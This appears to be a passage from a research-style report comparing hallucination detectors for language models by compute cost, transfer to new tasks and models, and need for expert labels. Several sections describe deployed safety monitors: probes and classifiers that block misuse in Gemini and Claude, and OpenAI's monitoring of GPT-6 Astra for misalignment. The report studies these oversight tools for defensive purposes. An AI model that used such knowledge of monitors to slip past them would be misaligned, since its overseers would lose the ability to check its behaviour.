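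The increase in arithmetic is somewhat smaller. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and about half of that is for computing the changes to the parameters, which an attack step doesn't need. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of arithmetic, an update takes 3 and an attack step takes 2. Seven attack steps and an update take 17 units, about 5.7 times as much as the update alone.

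"Free" adversarial training avoids most of this extra computation by using each backward pass twice. The pass that computes the parameter updates can also compute the changes to the pixels with almost no extra computation, so the method applies both at once. It repeats this several times on each batch to build up the attack, and goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. The disadvantage is that each attack step targets the network as it was before the latest update.

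"Fast" adversarial training uses a single large attack step, so K is 1 and each update takes two passes. It starts the attack from a random point among the allowed changes to reduce single-step training's usual weakness against multi-step attacks. Training can still fail suddenly, so developers need to keep testing the network against a stronger attack.

For text, much of the computation goes into finding hard examples. In Hallucination Self-Play, the detector examines every fabricated answer ten times before the generator gets its reward. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 samples in each training stage and eight attempts per prompt, so one round of generator training takes about 80,000 fabrications and 800,000 detector runs. Training the detector then takes another 80,000 attempts, and its previous version also scores the fabrications chosen for that stage. They ran all of this on eight Nvidia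 A100 GPUs, which is a lot for a hobbyist but modest for a company.

These multipliers apply only during training. A network trained with eight passes per update runs at the same speed as one trained the ordinary way, and a detector trained by self-play examines each answer once.

Probes usually take little compute to train. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough for a linear probe on one layer. It cites an earlier finding that truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800.

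Very long inputs are an exception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Some inputs had about a million tokens. If each token has 4,000 activations stored at two bytes each, the activations for one such input take up 8 GB, and the full dataset did not fit in the chips' memory. Moving data in and out made training 22 times as expensive as on short inputs. The researchers largely avoided this by redesigning the probe. One new design, trained only on short inputs, had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long ones.

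### The cost of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders take far more computing to train than probes. The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

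Eight billion tokens, each with 3,584 four-byte activations, take up about 100 tebibytes for one position in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations to train many autoencoders on the same data. They estimate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as recomputing them.

They also report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips take 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens when training an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Training autoencoders for the 13 layers that HalluSAE reads would need roughly 2,500 chip-hours and 1,300 tebibytes of storage.

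Chen and co-authors did not have to train their own autoencoders, because Gemma Scope is free to download. Their own training took about eight GPU-hours: three to choose the layers, five to choose the features and less than one to train the probe. A developer whose model has no public autoencoders would need much more compute. However, more suites are becoming available. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen Scope.

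### Human analysis time

Circuit analysis takes a lot of human work as well as computing. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours to understand the circuits its method found, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about 75 working weeks. Developers could still analyze a handful of recurring errors this way, but nobody could check every answer.

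Human attackers are another expense. Redwood's contractors, using a tool, needed 26 minutes to find each failure in the final injury classifier, twice as long as with the original classifier. At that rate, finding 1,000 more failures would take about 430 hours.

Reviewing flags can easily cost more than producing them. Suppose a model's answer costs 0.3 cents and a reviewer costs $30 an hour. Ten extra samples for each of 1,000 answers would cost $30. Reviewing the 135 flags in the earlier example, at five minutes each, would cost about $338, of which $238 would go on false alarms. A sampling method that halved the false alarms would save $119, about four times its computing cost. A cheap detector therefore saves no money if it sends reviewers many more correct answers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* did not measure the cost of human review, so it makes no claim about whether its monitors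 are worthwhile overall.

### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. They wanted the benefit of sampling without its computation, which they put at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary generation. For each training question, the model generates one answer at low temperature, and the researchers record its activations at one token. The model then generates ten more answers. The researchers compute the semantic entropy from these and label it high or low, so nobody has to judge whether the answers are correct.

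Training the probe on 1,000 questions requires generating 10,000 extra answers, as many as ordinary semantic entropy needs to check 1,000 answers. The probe therefore starts to save computation once it has checked about as many answers as it had training questions.

The probe came close to the sampling methods at detecting wrong answers but was less accurate. *SEReDeEP* (2025) puts the loss at about 10% of precision, though this figure comes from a brief summary of other researchers' work, not a new measurement. Compared with probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, the probe had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher on unfamiliar question sets and performed about the same on familiar ones.

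The probe may succeed partly by recognising types of question. Kossen and co-authors suspect this for a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low entropy because they have few possible answers. To test whether the probe also responds to the model's uncertainty, they gave Llama-2-7B a passage that made the answer easy to work out. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it had not been trained with such passages.

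The probe can also read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with only slightly lower accuracy. A system could then search for a source first instead of generating an answer it would probably discard. But the probe learns to predict semantic entropy, so it probably also misses errors that the model makes consistently.

### Fewer samples and smaller detectors

Taking five samples instead of ten roughly halves the computation needed for sampling but makes an unstable answer look stable more often. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, ten samples all contain that answer in about 11% of cases. With five samples, this happens in 33% of cases, and with three in 51%. Reducing the number of samples matters less when answers vary more. If the most common answer has a probability of 50%, five samples all contain it only 3% of the time.

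A small dedicated detector can replace a large model as judge. A model's computation is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. If a detector with 4 billion parameters reads the same text as an answering model with 70 billion, it adds about 6% to the computation. If the answering model also has 4 billion parameters, the detector doubles the computation. A detector that writes out its reasoning adds more. The loss of accuracy can be small. After two rounds of self-play, the 4-billion-parameter detector described earlier came within two points of GPT-5.2 on LLM-AggreFact.

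Probes can sometimes also replace large models used as judges. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes outperformed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku at recognising harmful prompts in preliminary tests. Both models are now old, and judging factual errors may require knowledge that a probe cannot supply.

### Staged checking

A system can run a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one only on the most suspicious. Suppose the cheap check costs 1.1 and the expensive one 10, both including the original answer. If the system sends a tenth of the answers to the second check, each of those costs 9 more, because the original answer already exists. The average is

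1.1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 2.0

In general, with costs c₁ and c₂ and a share s of answers sent on, the average cost is c₁ + s(c₂ − 1).

Staged checking uses less compute but lowers recall, because the second check never examines an error that the first one missed. If 1,000 answers contain 50 errors and the first check has an AUROC of 0.70, the most suspicious tenth contains only about 14 of the errors, assuming scores follow the usual bell curves. If the second check catches 80% of those, the system finds 11 of the 50 errors. Sending 30% of the answers to the second check raises this to about 23, but average compute rises to 3.8. Staged checking therefore works best when the first check is good, and it doesn't help with consistent errors that the first check scores as normal.

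Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. Their system accepts inputs with a very low probe score, flags those with a very high score, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model, which takes more compute than the probe.

### Detectors in production

By 2026, large developers were using activation probes in products to stop misuse rather than to catch factual errors. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind had deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to guard against cyberattacks. They estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same classification. Using a second model about as capable as the first to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service.

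The probes were also nearly as accurate. According to the paper's text, the best one outperformed all the language models, but the main table lists a weighted error of 2.50% for it and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A staged system that combined a probe with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies that Flash did only about 2% of the work it would have done on its own. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain, but the difference in cost is too large to be due to chance.

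Anthropic's experience shows how quickly the compute needed for a detector can fall. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that stop users from getting dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons, from its Claude models. The first version added about 23% to the compute used. A more robust replacement, which read each answer together with the question, added about one and a half times as much compute as the first version.

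The researchers then added a first-stage classifier, about a third the size of the second-stage one, which examined all the traffic and passed on about 10%. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per conversation it examines, the first stage uses 1/3 of a unit per conversation and the second averages 0.1. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share the researchers report. Together with newer models and faster software, the two-stage design reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier alone reduced it by a factor of three, so staging accounted for only part of the reduction.

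The first stage now used most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on Claude's own activations and combined another probe with the classifier in the second stage. The final system used one fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier. If that classifier added about 35% to the computation needed, the final system should add about 0.9%. This agrees with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which *Exstill* reports.

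According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use outside the company by GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, for signs of misalignment, and says this takes significant compute.

The savings may also be smaller for factual errors. Anthropic's final system flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, because few people ask about chemical weapons. If 17% of a model's answers are wrong, the first stage has to send on at least 17% of all answers to catch every error, and more if it also flags correct ones. If it sent on 20%, the staged check in the earlier example would use 2.9 units of compute. The second stage may also have to search for documents, which takes more compute and time.

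### Where the complaint holds

The table compares the methods by each kind of cost. The cost of checking includes writing the original answer. Human time excludes reviewing flags, which every method requires if people act on the flags.

| Method | Training | Checking | Delay | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token entropy | Only a threshold | 1.1 | Negligible | Little |
| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over normal cases | About 1.0 | Negligible | Checking harmless anomalies |
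| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy | Only a threshold | About 5 to 11, more with a large judge | Small if samples run in parallel | Little |
| Linear probe | Small, except on very long inputs | 1.0 to 1.3 | Negligible | Labelling answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | Ten samples per question | About 1.0 | Negligible | Little |
| HalluSAE | 8 GPU-hours, plus the autoencoders | 2.3, probably reducible | Small | Labelling answers |
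| Min-max training, seven steps | 8 passes per update | No extra cost | None | Little for images |
| Detector trained by self-play | Over 800,000 detector runs per round | One run of a small model | Needs the whole answer | Labels for the first stage |
| Classifier trained against people | Repeated retraining | One run of the classifier | Needs the whole text | 13 to 44 minutes per failure |
| Circuit analysis | Large, if it needs new dictionaries | Impractical for every answer | Hours | A few hours per prompt |

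Anomaly detection takes a lot of compute when it relies on repeated sampling, but not when it uses token probabilities or distances between activations. With adversarial training, building the detector takes a lot of compute but running it does not, and shortcuts have greatly reduced the compute needed for images. In interpretability, analyzing circuits and training new sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute, but probes are among the detectors that need the least.

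Even repeated sampling can be affordable if the answer is valuable enough. At the prices assumed earlier, ten extra samples cost three cents per answer. A free chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would cost $30 million more a day to run, but three cents is negligible for a hospital checking a drug dose.

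## Scalability to larger models, longer answers and new tasks

A detector scales if it still separates right answers from wrong ones when the model is larger, the answers are longer or the task is new. A linear probe may fail to scale in this sense even though it adds almost no computation to a model of any size. For example, it may stop working when users switch from trivia to contract law.

### Detectors that recognise the task

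*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, a September 2025 paper from Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw, provides the most discouraging evidence about new tasks. It examined ReDeEP, then the leading activation-based detector, on the RAGTruth dataset. ReDeEP judges answers that should follow a supplied document. It measures how much the model attends to the document and how much the layers where models seem to store facts change its predictions. Little attention and large changes suggest that the model is relying on memory. On texts by LLaMA-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.73 when scoring single tokens and 0.75 when scoring longer chunks.

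A rule that looked only at the type of task did almost as well. As mentioned earlier, flagging every text written from structured data, and nothing else, gave an AUROC of 0.71. The test set has 150 texts by LLaMA-2-7B for each of three tasks. Annotators found hallucinations in 123 of the texts written from structured data, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated texts and wrongly flags 27 of 224 faithful ones. For a detector with only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of faithful texts left unflagged:

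(123/226 + 197/224) / 2 ≈ 0.71

The same shortcut could have raised ReDeEP's score. If you pair each hallucinated text with each faithful one, about 73% of the pairs contain texts from different tasks, so a detector can rank many of them correctly just by recognising the task. Within a single task, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for texts written from structured data. The structured data are in JSON, a computer format whose many braces and quotation marks make the task easy to recognise.

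The Samsung researchers then took detectors tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. ReDeEP, SAPLMA, a linear probe and two other detectors had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. On a third dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly but 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

Some of the drop may have other causes. People labelled the hallucinations in RAGTruth, while a language model graded the SQuAD answers, so the standard for an error may differ between the two datasets. The main results also come from Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards. The researchers say their results don't prove that transfer is impossible.

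Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got better results on RAGTruth itself in *Grounding Probes*, where they trained a linear probe on 15,090 labelled responses from six models. The probe uses the activations of a separate "observer" model as it processes the document, the question and the finished response. Across four observers, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 on texts written from structured data, 0.86 to 0.87 on answers and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. Because it did well within each task, recognising the task can't explain its success.

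The probe could still have scored higher by identifying which model wrote a text, since GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its responses and some weaker models in more than half. But when the researchers left one model's texts out of the training data, AUROC fell by only about 0.02. This suggests the probe detects something more general than one model's style, at least within RAGTruth.

### Newer tests of transfer

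Several 2026 studies repeat the Samsung finding with other detectors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons whose activity predicted errors in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The data covered six fields: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgment and computer code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.78 on the field they were trained on and 0.56 on the others.

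Law and science were a partial exception. Classifiers trained on law scored 0.70 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.72 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields require structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice tests, so the classifiers may have learned something about the format. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, far below chance. But some test sets had as few as 26 cases. The finance task was also to label the sentiment of sentences, and a mistake there is not really a hallucination.

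*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two question sets, tested them on a third and found no robust transfer. It suggests that the datasets differed too much in answer format and type of error. *TDGNet* (2026) reports AUROCs of mostly 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between tasks in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several steps instead of writing it token by token.

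Other detectors transfer better. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes one that uses a model's responses to small perturbations. After training on TriviaQA, it had an average AUROC of about 0.73 on DROP, a reading-comprehension set, without adjustment. Results ranged from 0.85 for Mistral to about 0.61 for Llama. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a recall of about 34% at a 10% false positive rate.

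*HACK* (2025) studied errors that models make even though they know the answer. Probes trained on such errors in some prompt settings lost less than 5% of their performance in another. This was an easier test, because the wording around the questions changed but the kind of error didn't. The result from Obeso and colleagues is more impressive, because their probes learned to detect invented names but also caught many mathematical errors. Both results fit the Samsung paper's advice to target specific kinds of hallucination.

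A detector that ranks answers well on a new task may still have the wrong threshold. *HalluScan* tuned thresholds on question sets where models were mostly wrong, then applied them to one where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong. F1 was 0.06, about the same as flagging everything (0.05). On other sets with high error rates, the same thresholds gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85, but flagging everything would score about 0.85 on a set where 74% of answers are wrong. *HalluScan* acknowledges that these figures mostly reflect the error rates.

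*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the false passages within a text, found that detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. One therefore reported far too many hallucinations on question sets where few answers contained any. A developer can correct a detector's threshold with a sample of labelled answers from the new task, but this doesn't help if the detector's AUROC has fallen to 0.5, the level of chance.

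### Biographies and mathematics

Methods that compare several answers don't learn from labelled activations, so they might transfer more easily. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, tested this on the GPT-3 biographies from the original SelfCheckGPT study and on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one at random to judge by comparing it with the other four.

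The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100, for finding wrong answers and for finding right ones. The values for random guessing are the percentages of wrong and right answers in each dataset.

| Method | Biographies, wrong | Biographies, right | Mathematics, wrong | Mathematics, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 | 13.7 |
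| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 14.9 |
| Contradiction model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 87.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 93.4 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 94.0 | 74.1 | 93.9 | 24.3 |

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle to recognise right solutions, but they are too generous in saying that the methods detect wrong ones well. GPT-4o got 86% of the problems wrong, so even random guessing scores 86.3 for finding wrong solutions. Word counts do no better than guessing, and the contradiction model does barely better. Using a language model as judge helps, though much less than on the biographies. The older GPT-3.5 was, surprisingly, the better judge of mathematics.

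Training on mathematics did not solve the problem. After training on solutions that people had marked step by step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged almost every solution as wrong, including almost all of the correct ones. Its F1 for wrong solutions was 0.93, the same score a detector would get by flagging every solution.

Mathematics is hard for these methods partly because two solutions can differ only in the last step, while two correct solutions can look completely different. The researchers judged the biographies sentence by sentence, but they judged mathematical solutions whole because they found the text difficult to split. The answers were therefore longer as well as on a new subject, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

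### Larger models

Researchers rarely know which facts were in a model's training data, which makes it hard to study how errors change with model size. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models only on a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact has three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the first two parts of a fact and asked for the third. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched no fact in the training data.

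On the same data, larger models trained for longer made fewer errors. The best model was still wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen during training, or 1.5% of the time at temperature 0. The researchers trained separate detectors for each model. The most accurate kind was a copy of the model with all of its weights retrained to judge answers.

Hron and colleagues concluded that the errors of larger models are harder to detect. The detectors were more accurate on larger models, but accuracy is misleading when few answers are wrong. They therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell as models grew.

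Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the area depends on how many answers are wrong. They write that it doesn't, but the values for random guessing in the last table show that it does. Precision falls as errors become rarer, as in the earlier examples with different base rates, so the curve drops even if the detector separates right from wrong answers equally well. At least part of the decline could therefore come from larger models making fewer errors. Comparing AUROCs would show how much, because AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate.

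Newer AUROC results show no such decline. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, averaging over seven datasets. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and that of perplexity was 0.64, 0.65 and 0.67. The models come from different Llama releases, so size is not the only difference between them, but detection was no harder on the larger ones. Vaddi and Vaddi found no clear trend between 3 and 8 billion parameters, though that is a narrow range. In MOOD, the benefit of adding anomaly detection to misbehaviour detectors held up in larger Qwen models but nearly disappeared in the largest Gemma model.

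Errors may still be hard to detect in larger models. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors made up a larger share of errors in larger models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) attributes some of these errors to misleading correlations in the training data. For example, a model might guess someone's nationality from their surname and give the same confident answer every time. The paper reports that such errors escape standard detectors and persist as models grow.

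The results of Rathmayr and colleagues also suggest that errors are somewhat harder to detect in better models. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on all six models together, but only 0.40 on the two that hallucinated least (in about 10% of their responses). If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, the lower error rate alone would have reduced F1 to roughly 0.5. The rest of the drop could be because the remaining errors are subtler, or just because the threshold suited these models badly.

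None of this evidence covers the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Longer answers

RAGTruth contains a description of an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara that LLaMA-2-7B wrote from structured data. The description gives the correct location, rating and outdoor seating, but it also lists free WiFi, which the restaurant does not have according to the data. The mistake is two words in a paragraph of about a hundred, and nothing in the style marks it as wrong.

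A detector can deal with such cases by splitting an answer into short claims, such as "The restaurant has outdoor seating" and "The restaurant has free WiFi", and checking each one. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the detector replaces "it" with the restaurant's name. It then scores each claim by comparing it with the document or, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies, by turning it into questions and asking the model each question several times. Finally, it either highlights the suspicious claims or combines the scores into a single score for the whole answer.

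Even a low error rate per claim leads to many pages with an error. If each of n claims is false with probability e, independently of the others, then

P(at least one false claim) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each page makes 50 claims and errors are independent, a 2% error rate puts at least one false claim on 64% of pages. At 0.5%, the figure is still 22%. In practice errors tend to cluster, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name. If the same number of false claims came in groups of five, only about 18% of pages would contain any at the 2% rate, but each of those pages would have at least five.

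False alarms add up in the same way. A claim detector with a 10% false positive rate would flag at least one claim on over 99% of entirely correct pages. Flagging only 10% of such pages would require a false positive rate of about 0.2% per claim. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector that catches 80% of false claims at a 10% false positive rate would catch only about 23% of them at this lower rate.

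Highlighting makes the problem more manageable, because at the original threshold a reader would have to check about five highlighted claims on a correct page instead of all 50. But a system that has to accept or reject a whole page automatically can't use highlighting, so long answers are a serious problem for it even if the detector is good.

Rathmayr and colleagues' probes score a whole response from the observer's activations, averaged over all its tokens, so a single false phrase affects the score less in a longer response. Another detector, LettuceDetect, scores each token, and the researchers used the highest token score as the score for the response. On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.86 and the best probe 0.89. A weighted average of the two scores reached 0.92, which suggests that the detectors catch partly different errors.

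Tests on long answers also need a simple baseline that uses only length. Ranking RAGTruth's answers to questions by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.71, probably in part because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. For summaries, the same ranking was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. In the *Grounding Probes* design, the observer reads at most 4,096 tokens, starting with the document, so if the document is long, it never checks the end of the response.

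Splitting an answer into separate claims doesn't suit every kind of answer. The steps of a mathematical solution depend on each other, so a small early mistake can make every later result wrong even if each later step is valid. Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. A summary of a drug trial may contain no false claims but leave out a dangerous side effect.

### What outsiders can use

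The table shows which methods become possible at each of the three levels of access described earlier.

| What the developer releases | Methods this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | SelfCheckGPT, the discrete version of semantic entropy, detectors trained on text, checks against documents |
| Token probabilities as well | Perplexity, token entropy, the full version of semantic entropy |
| Activations as well | Probes on the model itself, Mahalanobis distance, EigenScore, HaloScope, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis |

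If a developer gives customers only a model's text output, they can't use most of the methods that need the least computation, but they can still sample several answers or run a second model. Adversarial training is less affected, because outsiders who can't retrain a closed model can still train their own detector on its answers.

The probe of Rathmayr and colleagues reads the activations of a public model, called the observer, so it can check text from any source, including GPT-4. It worked nearly as well with an observer of 3 billion parameters (AUROC 0.88) as with one of 14 billion (0.89). When the researchers instead asked the observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, the AUROC of their answers was only 0.42 to 0.73.

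They take this as evidence that the activations contain information that the observer's verdict leaves out. That may be true, but the comparison is unequal because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses and the observer was given only an instruction. LettuceDetect, which was also trained on RAGTruth's labels but judges from the text, came within about 0.03 of the best probe. Much of the probe's advantage over the untrained verdicts could therefore come from the labels.

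Observers are also better suited to detecting faithfulness errors than factual ones. An observer needs only the restaurant's data to detect the invented WiFi, but it must have learned the correct birth date to detect a wrong one in an answer from memory. A small public model has often learned fewer facts than the closed model it is checking.

### New models and new versions

A probe trained on one model generally fails on another. Deng and colleagues trained detectors on models from two families and tested them on models from a third. SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes had average AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.52 on the third family. Ordinary semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.69 to 0.72 on the same models.

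The failure is unsurprising, because each model arranges information differently in its activations. Suppose one model represents two tokens as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe trained on the first model would not work on the second. But the distance between the two tokens is √2 in both, so a detector that uses such relations might still work.

The CHORD detector relies on this idea. It divides the activations into blocks and learns from how the blocks relate across layers and tokens. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the known models as new, which favours signs of error that several models share. Its average AUROC on unfamiliar models was about 0.8. However, the test questions were of the same kind as in training, so the result doesn't show that CHORD can handle a new model and a new task together. CHORD also needs the new model's activations,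 so it is useful to developers but not to customers of a closed model.

These experiments compare different models rather than successive versions of the same model. A probe might well still work after a light update that barely changes most of the model's weights, but a version trained from scratch is effectively a new model. Even changing the precision with which the computer stores numbers can matter. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Developers should therefore retest a model's probes after compressing it to save memory.

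Rebuilding a probe takes little computing time. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes per observer to process all 15,090 responses and fit the probe. New labels may not always be needed either. Probes trained by Obeso and colleagues worked almost as well on other models' text, so a developer could probably run old labelled answers through the new version and train on the resulting activations. However, the new version may make different kinds of errors.

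The provider of a closed model can replace it without giving customers a say. Methods that compare sampled answers still work after the change, and an observer's probe doesn't need rebuilding because the observer stays the same. But the old threshold may no longer fit for either method, so customers need to label a fresh sample of answers to check how many flags are still correct.

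## Domain knowledge and expert labels

Anyone with a search engine can label a new sample of trivia answers, but labelling answers about medicine or law may take professional training. The step at which developers need this expertise depends on the method.

### One wrong dose

Suppose a chatbot tells the parents of a 12-kilogram child to give 300 mg of paracetamol at a time. The usual dose is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, so the child should get 120 to 180 mg.

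An anomaly detector that uses activations needs a collection of normal answers, and somebody has to decide what is normal. Adults commonly take 500 or 1,000 mg, so 300 mg would hardly stand out as an overdose among answers for adults, but it might among answers about toddlers. Whoever builds the collection also has to check the doses to keep wrong answers out.

Methods that compare sampled answers need no such collection, but they have to identify which answers agree. One answer might recommend 300 mg and another 12.5 ml of a syrup containing 120 mg per 5 ml. These are the same dose, but a model that groups answers by meaning could easily put them in different groups.

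In adversarial training, somebody has to judge whether an invented error is actually wrong. A generator prompted to write a wrong dose might produce 150 mg, which differs from the reference answer of 180 mg but is within the usual range. A detector trained to flag that dose would learn to reject good advice. A pharmacist would not label it an error, and could also think of subtler errors, such as giving the right dose too often.

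A probe needs answers labelled right or wrong. Labelling a dose of 300 mg is easy for anyone who looks up the range and multiplies by the child's weight. A dose of 200 mg is harder to label, because one labeller might call it an error and another harmless rounding.

Naming features is optional, since the detector's score is the same whatever they are called. A researcher might find a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on the 300 mg answer, read the texts that activate it most, and call it "children's medicines". A pharmacist might notice that every one of those texts gives too large a dose, and a name based on that would be more useful to a reviewer.

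Setting the threshold requires a judgment about harm. If missing an error is m times as bad as flagging a correct answer, and the detector estimates a probability p that an answer is wrong, it should flag the answer when

p > 1/(1 + m)

If missing an overdose and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing an overdose is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A machine learning engineer can calculate the threshold but has no special insight into how bad a missed overdose is compared with a false alarm.

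Finally, someone has to judge each flag. The parents are poorly placed to do this, but a pharmacist could do it in about a minute. Unlike the other steps, this one has to be repeated for as long as the detector is in use.

### What correct examples alone can teach

Textbooks are full of correct statements, so these are easier to collect than labelled errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues studied mathematically whether a hallucination detector could learn from correct statements alone (*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2025).

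They define a language as the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a countable collection of candidate languages, which can be numbered L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. It can check whether any statement belongs to any candidate, but it isn't told which candidate is the true language, K. An adversary shows it the statements in K one by one, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show them all.

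The detector can also check whether a given statement is in G, the set of statements the model produces. After each new example, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, that is, whether G contains any statement outside K. The detector succeeds in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on.

In the researchers' example, the statements are whole numbers and Lᵢ contains the multiples of i. If K is L₂, the even numbers, a model that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, because they are all even, but a model that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

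Their first theorem states that a detector shown only correct statements can succeed for a collection exactly when a learner could identify K from the same statements. The proof has two halves:

- Given a learner that identifies K, the detector adopts the learner's current guess and checks a growing list of statements for any that the model produces but the guess excludes. Once the guess has settled on K, any false statement the model produces eventually appears on the list.
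- Given a successful detector, a learner discards every candidate that lacks a statement already shown. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that contains all of K and something more. The learner picks the first candidate that passes both tests, considering one more candidate at each step, and eventually settles on K.

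Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification, and few do. Karbasi and colleagues appear to be mistaken in writing that no detector exists for the multiples. If K is the even numbers, the adversary might start with 12, 8 and 20, but it must eventually show 2, and it can never show anything smaller. A learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number so far will therefore identify K, and a detector can use its guess.

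Detection fails for the collection {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose the model produces every positive whole number, and an adversary shows the detector examples from the true set, K. The adversary first shows 1 repeatedly. If K were {1}, the model would be hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually report this. When it does, the adversary shows 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every positive whole number, so K is the full set and the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely many times. If the detector instead stops reporting hallucinations while the adversary repeats some number n, it fails in the case where K is {1, …, n}.

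Labelled errors solve the problem. In the second theorem, the adversary shows every possible statement, labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds that the model produces a statement labelled false. If K is {1, 2, 3}, the adversary eventually shows 4 with the label "false", and the detector finds that the model produces 4. If K contains every whole number, the adversary never labels a number false. The same strategy works for every countable collection.

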